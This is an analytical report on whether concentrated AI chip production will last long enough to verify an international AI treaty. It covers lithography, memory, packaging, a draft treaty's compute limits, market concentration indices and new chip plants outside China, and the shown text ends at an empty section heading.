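# Will chip production stay concentrated long enough to negotiate an AI treaty?

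## How AI chips are made and what a treaty would need from the supply chain

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large artificial intelligence models. It consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and fast memory beside them in the same package. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of Nvidia's designs. To print the finest patterns on the silicon, TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells.

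Many proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on the concentration of chip production. A government that promises not to train models above a certain size must be able to show its rivals that it is keeping the promise. Code and trained models are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects made in a small number of plants, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave and check where they go. Governing AI through the few firms and plants that its chips depend on is called chokepoint governance.

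The best-known statement of the idea comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated computing power high on four properties and found that none of the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) matched it. Large data centres are easy to detect, the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and a few suppliers dominate the supply chain. They likened computing power to uranium in this respect. They also warned that the supply chain could change, which might make computing power harder to govern.

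The concentration of chip production is changing as China funds its own chip industry. Governments would need time to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and set up inspections. Whether they would have that time depends partly on how the chips are made, because some steps are much harder to copy than others.

### From design to data centre

The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow, since researchers now express computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would do the same work. Nvidia's engineers lay out the chip's circuits with chip-design software, most of it American. Nvidia then sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms.

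The foundry starts with a bare silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. It deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, etches the film along that pattern, and repeats these steps for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and a wafer spends around three months in the plant. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. Foundries name each generation of their technology, called a process node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm). Smaller numbers mean denser chips, although the number no longer measures any physical feature.

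The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class node. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that TSMC made most AI chips on versions of that node, and that probably only two or three plants used it. Samsung and Intel are the other companies near the leading edge. SMIC, China's largest foundry, mass-produces 7 nm-class chips.

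Logic dies are of little use for large models without memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical electrical connections running through it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. HBM may be the part that China currently finds hardest to replace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, identifies it as the main bottleneck in production at Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

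Advanced packaging connects the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Other companies then mount the packaged chips on boards, build the boards into servers and install the servers in data centres.

An inspector could check the number of chips a plant declares against the parts it received. To compare the demand for parts with their supply, Epoch AI converts each designer's chip volumes into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM, allowing for the weeks or months between making the parts and selling the chip. An inspector could do the calculation in reverse, from parts to chips. An H100 has one logic die and five working stacks of HBM. If a packaging plant received 500,000 stacks and declared 60,000 finished H100s, which would contain 300,000 stacks, its managers would have to account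 for the other 200,000.

No country carries out all these steps itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany together hold an advantage at nearly every step. CSET judges that any of them, including the United States, would find it very difficult and costly to rebuild the whole chain at home.

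### How older lithography can stand in for EUV

ASML's monopoly is in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The older method, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. China has immersion DUV machines but cannot buy EUV ones, so how far a chipmaker can get with immersion DUV matters a great deal to how long chip production stays concentrated.

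The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and in practice goes no lower than about 0.28. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its narrowest lines are about 40 nm wide. EUV has a smaller numerical aperture of 0.33, but its wavelength is only 13.5 nm, so its narrowest lines are about 11 nm wide.

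The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip has lines about 20 nm wide, too narrow to print with a single immersion exposure. Engineers can instead split the pattern into two interleaved halves and print one after the other. They can also print a coarse set of lines, deposit material along both sides of each line, and remove the originals, which leaves twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating this process doubles the density again, so immersion machines can make chips of the 5 nm class. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV alone and introduced EUV later. SMIC also used immersion DUV alone to make the 7 nm processor that appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023.

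Extra passes reduce both throughput and yield. Each one takes machine time, usually with more rounds of deposition and etching, so a plant with the same machines produces fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up with the one before to within a few nanometres. As a hypothetical example, if each extra pass spoiled 1% of dies, thirty extra passes would spoil about a quarter of the dies (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

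Defects reduce yield more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. In the simplest model of yield, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the H100's, that share is 45% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 20% at 0.2. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones, but they still fall as dies get larger or defects become more common.

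A company can partly avoid the low yield of large dies by making two dies of 4 square centimetres and joining them in the package. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller dies have no defects. If the company tests them before joining them, each finished chip uses less than half as much silicon as the single large die would. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* discusses combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to get reasonable yields from SMIC's older nodes. This approach moves some of the difficulty from lithography to packaging.

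AI chips can therefore be made without EUV, but they are more expensive. Sastry and colleagues also note that this is possible, with a significant loss of efficiency. That loss might be too great for a commercial firm, but a government that wanted the chips for strategic reasons might accept it. This is presumably why CSET recommended controls on immersion machines as well as on EUV.

### The treaty design

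Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty that relies on this supply chain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and call their numbers best guesses.

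The central rule is a training compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) notes that such thresholds already appear in prominent proposals and in legislation. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of models that existed before the treaty came into force would have to stay below 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low compared with current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴.

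To make the threshold enforceable, the draft also limits hardware. Any connected group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and states would have 120 days after the treaty came into force to find and gather them. The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds. Under the draft's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, with chips running at half their peak speed), 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could train a small model but would take impractically long to train a prohibited one.

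This protection weakens quickly as the number of hidden chips grows. By the same calculation, about 390 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Factories make millions of AI chips, so even a tiny fraction diverted on the way to the declared data centres would matter.

The third part of the design would therefore have inspectors track new chips from the making of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were running in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not track it. Members could trade chips freely under supervision, but every transfer of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a state could join, build up an industry and then leave. States outside the treaty would generally get neither chips nor machines. The draft also provides for caps on annual chip output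 and restricts research into better ways of making AI chips.

Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

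Tracking new production would not cover chips already in use. Scher and colleagues say states would have to find those too, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The supply chain is less helpful for finding them. Sales records show where many chips went, but smuggled chips leave few records.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) restates the design and asks how governments could lose the ability to carry it out. Barnett is one of the draft's four authors, so this is not an independent endorsement. He argues for keeping the supply chain concentrated because inspectors would then have fewer plants to watch and could follow new chips as they enter the market. If production spread, he argues, the change would be hard to reverse. States would also have more reason to refuse verification, and more efficient training methods would do more damage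 because more unwatched chips would be available to run them. He recommends that governments use export controls to slow the spread of chipmaking equipment, and at a minimum allow it to go only to places likely to accept inspection later. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and he lists several other ways governments could lose control that don't involve factories.

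That part of his argument looks sound, but nobody has yet tried to monitor chip production under a treaty. The claim that monitoring would be relatively easy is based on the small number of plants and on analogies with other inspection regimes.

### Denial and monitoring

Barnett's recommendation combines two separable uses of the supply chain, denial and monitoring. Denial means using control of a production step to keep chips or machines from a state that does not consent. Monitoring means counting and tracking chips from the plant onward, with the consent of the states that host the plants.

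The United States already has a policy of denying China advanced AI chips. In October 2022, it barred the sale to China of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that American rules also prohibit Chinese firms from having such chips made at foundries abroad. CSET argues for this approach on the grounds that democracies should keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips so that they can influence how it uses them, an argument that doesn't depend on China's agreement.

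The treaty would deny supplies only to non-members. China would be a founding member, with its own inspectors at other countries' plants and data centres, so the treaty needs China to agree to have its chips counted.

Suppose that China made all its own AI chips in ten known plants, with Chinese machines and Chinese memory. Foreign governments could no longer slow production by withholding supplies. But if China had signed a treaty that admitted inspectors, they could still count the chips made at those plants. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. It provided for inspections over thirteen years at plants that had made the missiles, and inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray the vehicles that came out. Chips would be harder to inspect, since inspectors can learn little about what a chip can do from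 its outside, and they would probably need to go inside the plants.

This example assumes that governments know where all the plants are. As long as every EUV machine comes from ASML, the company's delivery records are effectively a list of everywhere the most advanced chips could be made. If China built its own machines, foreign governments would have no such list and would need other ways to verify that there was no eleventh plant. Monitoring would therefore be harder, but not impossible, once China could no longer be denied the machines.

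Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. They also observe that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that a treaty needs. But a government that has spent years under export controls may be less inclined to trust the states that imposed them.

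### Four ways the concentration could end

People who predict whether the chip supply chain will stay concentrated often have different events in mind, four of which are worth distinguishing.

1. Self-sufficiency in chips: China makes enough AI chips for frontier training without foreign parts. The machines in its plants may still be foreign. This would end the denial of chips, although controls on new machines and spare parts could still slow the growth of production.

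2. Chinese immersion DUV: China makes its own immersion machines at scale, meaning enough of them to equip new plants and not a few trial units. Foreign governments would then lose most of their influence over how fast Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips could grow.

3. Chinese EUV: China uses its own EUV machines commercially, to make chips in volume. This would remove the penalty in yield and throughput that comes with repeated exposure. It would also give other countries a second place to buy the machines, if China chose to export them.

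4. Dispersal: production spreads to more states and sites than inspectors can cover. Only this directly ends monitoring.

They need not happen in that order. China could become self-sufficient in chips well before it can build lithography machines, because imported machines run for many years. Chip production could disperse inside China, outside it, or both. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, reports that Huawei is building its own plants in addition to SMIC's, and that export controls do not cover all of them.

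It is unclear how many chip plants would be too many to monitor. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which suggests a few dozen chip plants would be manageable if their host governments cooperated. A handful of plants in a state that refused inspection, or a single large undeclared plant, would be a worse problem.

The question is then how the time until each of these events compares with the time governments need to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and make it verifiable. Ansari (2026) makes a version of this comparison in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ansari expects tamper-resistant monitoring hardware for chips to take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as Ansari thinks the concentration may last. But the assessments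 of China's progress that Ansari cites differ widely, so how long the concentration will last is much less certain than how long the hardware will take. A treaty could also begin before the hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments granted access.

Chip production would need to stay concentrated only until roughly when the treaty came into force, since the treaty's limits on machine transfers and chipmaking research would then help keep it concentrated. It is doubtful that China would accept those limits, because it is building its chip industry to escape dependence on others. Scher and colleagues count access to chips and chipmaking as a reason for states to join, but that reason weakens for China as its own production grows. A treaty that depends on this incentive therefore probably has to come before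 China is self-sufficient. If China joined out of fear of AI itself, the treaty could come later, as long as production had not dispersed.

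## What market figures show about concentration today

Chip manufacturing has become more concentrated since 2024, at least by revenue. The most widely used figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that ranks the ten largest foundries each quarter. By its count, TSMC's share of global foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). Its share was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, 2026, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*).

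TSMC has published its third-quarter results since TrendForce's latest ranking. According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, its revenue was $46.7 billion. That is 16% more than TrendForce's figure for the second quarter. TSMC's competitors together grew by about 11% in the second quarter. If they grew at the same rate in the third, TSMC's share would be a little over 73%.

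Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 73% in both the first and second quarters of 2026, close to TrendForce's figure. TrendForce leaves out Samsung's chip-design division, while Counterpoint includes the work that Samsung's foundry does for Samsung's own logic chips. Even so, their figures for TSMC have differed by about two percentage points at most since mid-2025.

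The combined market share of China's three largest foundries (SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip) was 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 8.8% in 2025 and a peak of about 9.7% in 2022. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calculated these shares from TrendForce's figures, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). He attributes the decline to China adding capacity mostly on older nodes, while most new demand is for advanced ones. TSMC accounted for 78.7% of the revenue that the top ten foundries added between the first and second quarters. Tung's government has an interest in this conclusion, but his totals match the full table in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

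SMIC was nonetheless the fastest-growing of the ten that quarter, with revenue up 20% to $3.0 billion. TrendForce attributes the growth to early orders for PC and notebook parts, demand for networking chips and the minor chips used alongside AI processors, and a memory shortage that raised demand and prices for flash memory. It does not list AI processors themselves as a cause, so SMIC's total revenue is a poor guide to how many AI chips China makes.

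### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It approaches zero when a market has many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. For the five largest foundries in the second quarter of 2026, the calculation is:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,350

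The calculation uses the shares of TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, UMC (another Taiwanese foundry) and GlobalFoundries (an American one). Including every other foundry would add about ten points at most, because small shares add very little once squared. TSMC alone contributes 5,256. The same calculation on the annual shares in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives about 4,320 for 2024 and 5,000 for 2025.

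Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. For foundries, the number is now 1.9, down from 2.3 in 2024. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

The index can also be calculated by country, which is closer to what a treaty negotiator needs because the parties to a treaty are governments. Taiwanese companies (TSMC, UMC and two smaller firms) hold 78.0% of foundry revenue. Chinese companies hold 8.5%, South Korea's Samsung holds 5.9%, and the United States' GlobalFoundries holds 3.2%. These shares produce an index of about 6,200.

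### Concentration at each step

Foundry revenue covers everything from AI processors to chips for washing machines, and it leaves out the other steps in making an AI chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for many layers of the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026. The table below combines Akimitsu's values with TrendForce's shares. For AI chip design, the table gives only the square of the leading firm's share, so the true index is at least that high.

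| Step | Largest firm | Index by firm | Home countries of the firms | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands | Akimitsu, citing works from 2021 and 2022 |
| All foundry work | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 | Taiwan 78%, China 8.5%, South Korea 5.9% | TrendForce, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Mainly Taiwan | Akimitsu, from TrendForce data for 2025 |
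| HBM | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | South Korea and the United States | Akimitsu, from Counterpoint data for 2025 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86% | at least 7,400 | Mainly the United States | Akimitsu, from analysts' estimates for 2025 |

HBM has the lowest index in the table, but it isn't necessarily the weakest chokepoint. Its index of 4,174 reflects shares of 57%, 22% and 21% for the three suppliers. South Korea and the United States, which are allies, could together cut off nearly the whole supply. Even if Samsung took ten percentage points from SK Hynix, which would lower the index by about 500, the same two governments would still control the same plants.

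HBM market shares from 2025 are probably out of date, because Samsung was shipping its newest generation of HBM in volume by the third quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

The same article gives TrendForce's third-quarter shares for DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Samsung had 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, which gives an index of about 2,700, so DRAM is much less concentrated than HBM. About a tenth of DRAM revenue went to companies that the article doesn't name, presumably including CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. A firm that already makes DRAM still has to learn to stack it, but it has less to learn than a firm new to memory.

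The packaging figure needs more caution. Akimitsu squares TSMC's 90% and ignores the remaining 10%, but including it would raise the index by at most 100 points, to 8,200. The definition of the market matters more. CoWoS is TSMC's own method, so TSMC naturally does nearly all of it. Intel and several packaging contractors offer other ways of joining logic dies to HBM, and a broader definition that included them would give a lower number. The 90% is good evidence that today's AI chips depend on TSMC's packaging lines, but weaker evidence that no other firm could do the work.

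In lithography, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines puts the index at its maximum. Immersion DUV machines come almost entirely from ASML and Japan's Nikon, with ASML well ahead. The index for a market with two sellers is at least 5,000, so this step is also highly concentrated. But market shares measure only new sales, and China has been buying immersion machines for years. It would keep those machines even if suppliers stopped selling to it. Whether denying China lithography machines would work therefore depends on how many it already owns and how long it can keep them running.

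China also controls some chokepoints. Akimitsu reports that it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives a concentration index of 9,804. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, and Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply altogether. Countries that deny China chips and chipmaking machines can therefore expect China to withhold some supplies in return.

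### Does Taiwan make 90% of the most advanced chips?

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Akimitsu puts its share of leading-edge logic at 92%. That number appears in a table described as showing 2025 market figures, but Akimitsu credits it to work published in 2021.

The 92% figure for Taiwan appears to come from an April 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8%. Intel's plants did not count because its best process at the time was called 10 nm, although many engineers considered it comparable to TSMC's 7 nm. In a 2024 report, the same two organisations put Taiwan's share at 69% and South Korea's at 31% for 2022. Some of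 that change may be due to a different way of counting, but it is a good reason not to quote 92% as a current figure.

Company revenues allow a rough estimate of current concentration. TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) summarises TSMC's managers as saying advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue, so about $36 billion may have come from wafers. StorageNewsletter's *TSMC* (2026) reports that nodes of 7 nm or below brought in 77% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be about $28 billion.

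Samsung and SMIC are TSMC's main competitors at 7 nm and below, and their combined revenue from chips of all kinds was $6.3 billion. Even if all of that came from these nodes, TSMC would have about 82% of foundry revenue from them, and if half did, it would have about 90%. The other firms in the top ten work almost entirely on older nodes.

So 90% is still plausible as TSMC's share of foundry revenue from advanced chips. Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make them must be lower, because TSMC makes some in Arizona and Intel makes its own. A sensible summary for 2026 is that TSMC takes at least four-fifths of advanced foundry revenue and does most of its production in Taiwan.

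### What revenue shares cannot show

TSMC's share of revenue has risen partly because it charges more per wafer. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) records shipments of 12.9 million wafers in 2024 and 15.0 million in 2025, an increase of 16%. Revenue rose by 36%, so the average wafer brought in about 17% more. If revenue per wafer had stayed at its 2024 level and other foundries had earned what they did in 2025, TSMC's 2025 share would have been about 66.5% instead of 69.9%. On this calculation, well over half of the year's gain in share came from higher revenue per wafer.

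The gap has since widened. TSMC shipped 4.48 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, up 10% from 4.09 million a year earlier, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). Its revenue in dollars rose 41% over the same period.

Part of the reason is that customers are moving to more expensive nodes. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue from nodes of 7 nm and below. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports that the share was 79% a year later, with 8% from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm. Higher prices for the same node and more packaging work probably account for much of the rest.

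Volume and revenue occasionally move in opposite directions. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's shipments fell by 3% while its revenue rose by 2%. Chang and Huang cite TrendForce's explanation that demand for 3 nm chips had pushed up average prices. A treaty inspector would count wafers and dies, and revenue can overstate growth in those when prices rise.

Revenue by node is also a poor measure of AI chip production on its own, because the 3 nm lines make phone processors as well as AI chips. TSMC's high-performance computing category brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57% a year before, but Market Business News points out that this category is broader than AI.

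Foundry rankings also cover only chips made for customers, so they leave out Intel's production of its own processors, however advanced. A treaty would still have to cover those plants, because a plant that makes advanced processors for PCs and servers could make logic dies for AI. Estimates of Nvidia's share in AI chip design may have a similar gap. Google designs AI processors largely for its own data centres, and a count of chips sold on the open market would leave out many of them.

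Figures by country are also easy to misread, because they don't necessarily show where the plants are. TrendForce's ranking can be sorted by company headquarters, while TSMC breaks down its revenue by customer location. In the last quarter of 2025, 74% of that revenue came from North America and 9% from China, though TSMC made most of the chips in Taiwan. A company's share also stays the same when it opens plants abroad. TSMC is building 20 new plants, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx. If each one replaced an older plant and TSMC's sales stayed the same, the index would not change, even though seven sites would have moved to other countries.

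For monitoring, the number of sites matters more than the number of firms. A market with one company that has 40 plants in eight countries has an index of 10,000. A market with four equal companies that have one plant each has an index of only 2,500, but inspectors would find it far easier to cover. For denial, the number of firms usually matters more, since a government would rather pressure one company than four. The high values in the table are therefore better evidence about denial than about monitoring.

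A small share of a fast-growing market can still be large in absolute terms. SMIC's share of foundry revenue fell from 5.7% to 5.3% in 2025, but its revenue grew by 16%. In the second quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of the three largest Chinese foundries was 23% above their quarterly average for 2025, even though their combined share had fallen because TSMC grew faster.

For a treaty limit on training, too, the number of chips matters more than the share. Suppose the world made 10 million H100e of AI chips in a year and 1% of them, or 100,000 H100e, came from plants that no inspector could enter. If those chips used 16-bit arithmetic and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would provide about 100 times the computing power needed to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Under the draft treaty's assumption of faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, they would provide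 about 250 times the power needed.

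## What construction records show about new plants outside China

Unlike market shares, construction records show where chip plants are. Since 2021, the United States, Japan, the European Union and India have offered chipmakers large subsidies to build plants on their territory, partly because they fear that a war over Taiwan would cut off their chip supply. CSET had recommended such incentives alongside export controls.

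### The United States

The largest project is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. In 2020 the company planned to spend $12 billion there. It now plans to spend $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department attributes the latest $100 billion to a trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. The full plan covers ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

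Only one of the ten chip plants is operating. It has made chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a 5 nm-class process, and the City of Phoenix says its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The H100 uses a process of the same class, so this plant could make logic dies for AI chips of that generation.

The other plants are at very different stages:

- TSMC has finished the second building and is installing machines. It expects to make 3 nm chips in volume from the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.
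- The third plant, for 2 nm chips and the newer A16 process, should open by the end of the decade. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives September 2027 as the date for moving in the machines.
- TSMC had begun early work on the fourth plant and the first packaging plant by April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).
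- TSMC broke ground on the fifth plant on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes.

The remaining five are plans. When an analyst asked for a timetable for the latest $100 billion during TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei replied that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market. The $265 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much Arizona will produce by 2030.

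TSMC has said the first two plants will together make about 600,000 wafers a year. That is only about 3% of TSMC's annualized wafer shipments in the third quarter of 2026, but it is enough to matter for a treaty. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. Even if only a tenth of the wafers went to AI chips and half the dies on them worked, the two plants would make 1.8 million working dies of that size a year.

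TSMC secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act of 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The act also created a tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised in 2025 to 35% of the investment for plants that start construction before the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC and Samsung both planned to start building new plants in the last two months of that year.

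Samsung announced its first plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and expected it to open in the second half of 2024. In November 2026, *Samsung Texas plant could enter trial chip production by next month* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that Samsung was still preparing a trial run there. Customers have apparently reserved all of the plant's 2 nm capacity, according to *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (Wang, 2026). Samsung plans a second plant for HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack. It would install machines from February 2029 and start production in 2030, according to *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* (The News International). Samsung's CHIPS Act grants come to at most $4.7 billion.

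Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in 2025, about a year later than it had planned when it announced the plant. It announced its Ohio project in January 2022 and hoped to begin production there in 2025, but in February 2025 it moved the opening to 2030 or 2031. Intel wanted to match its spending to demand, and it had few outside customers.

Memory makers are building in the United States too. Micron announced a very large DRAM site in New York in October 2022 but did not break ground until January 2026, and it expects to start production there around 2030. Its new plant in Idaho should open sooner. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package HBM and aims to open it in 2028, though the memory dies would still come from South Korea.

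### Japan

Japan has subsidised both TSMC and a new company, Rapidus. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto opened on time at the end of 2024, about three years after the announcement, but its processes are too old for AI chips. TSMC originally planned to make chips of about 7 nm at the second plant. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the plant would make 3 nm chips instead, with volume production in 2028. Japan has promised up to ¥732 billion for this second plant.

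Rapidus matters more for concentration by firm, because it would be a fourth company at the leading edge outside China. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido. Japan's industry ministry has allocated about ¥3 trillion (roughly €17 billion) to Rapidus and is considering a guarantee on another ¥550 billion of loans, according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026).

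*Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has a working EUV line, produced prototype transistors in July 2025, and is adding advanced packaging at the same site. But prototype transistors are still far from a working chip. Rapidus was supposed to demonstrate SRAM, the small memory cells inside every processor, by the summer of 2026. It missed that date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

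In December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, though it still expects to make others in the year ending March 2028. Rapidus attributes the delay to customers' more demanding specifications, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. ANSA reports that the postponed chips are the high-performance ones for AI.

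Rapidus also had no customers committed to buying in volume in July 2026, according to James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. An executive at one potential customer explained in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) that a company that left TSMC for Rapidus might not be able to go back if Rapidus failed.

### South Korea, Europe and India

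Projects can be slow even in South Korea, which has experienced builders and suppliers nearby and supports its chipmakers mainly through tax credits. SK Hynix announced a group of memory plants at Yongin in 2019 and planned to start building the first in 2022. Disputes over land and water delayed the start until February 2025. Samsung halted work on its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek in early 2024, when demand was weak, and resumed in late 2025, after AI had revived demand.

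The European Union's most advanced plant is Intel's in Ireland, which has used EUV in volume production since 2023. Intel also planned two leading-edge plants in Magdeburg, with about €10 billion in German subsidies. It announced them in March 2022, postponed them in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden with €5 billion in public support, but it will make chips for cars and industry on nodes of 12 nm and above.

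India is further behind. Tata is building a plant in Gujarat with technology from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC. The plant is designed to make 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes, and the central government is paying half the cost. A larger venture between Foxconn and the Indian group Vedanta collapsed in 2023. Neither project was meant to make AI chips. India's packaging plants could eventually matter to a treaty, but they currently package simpler products.

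### Taiwan

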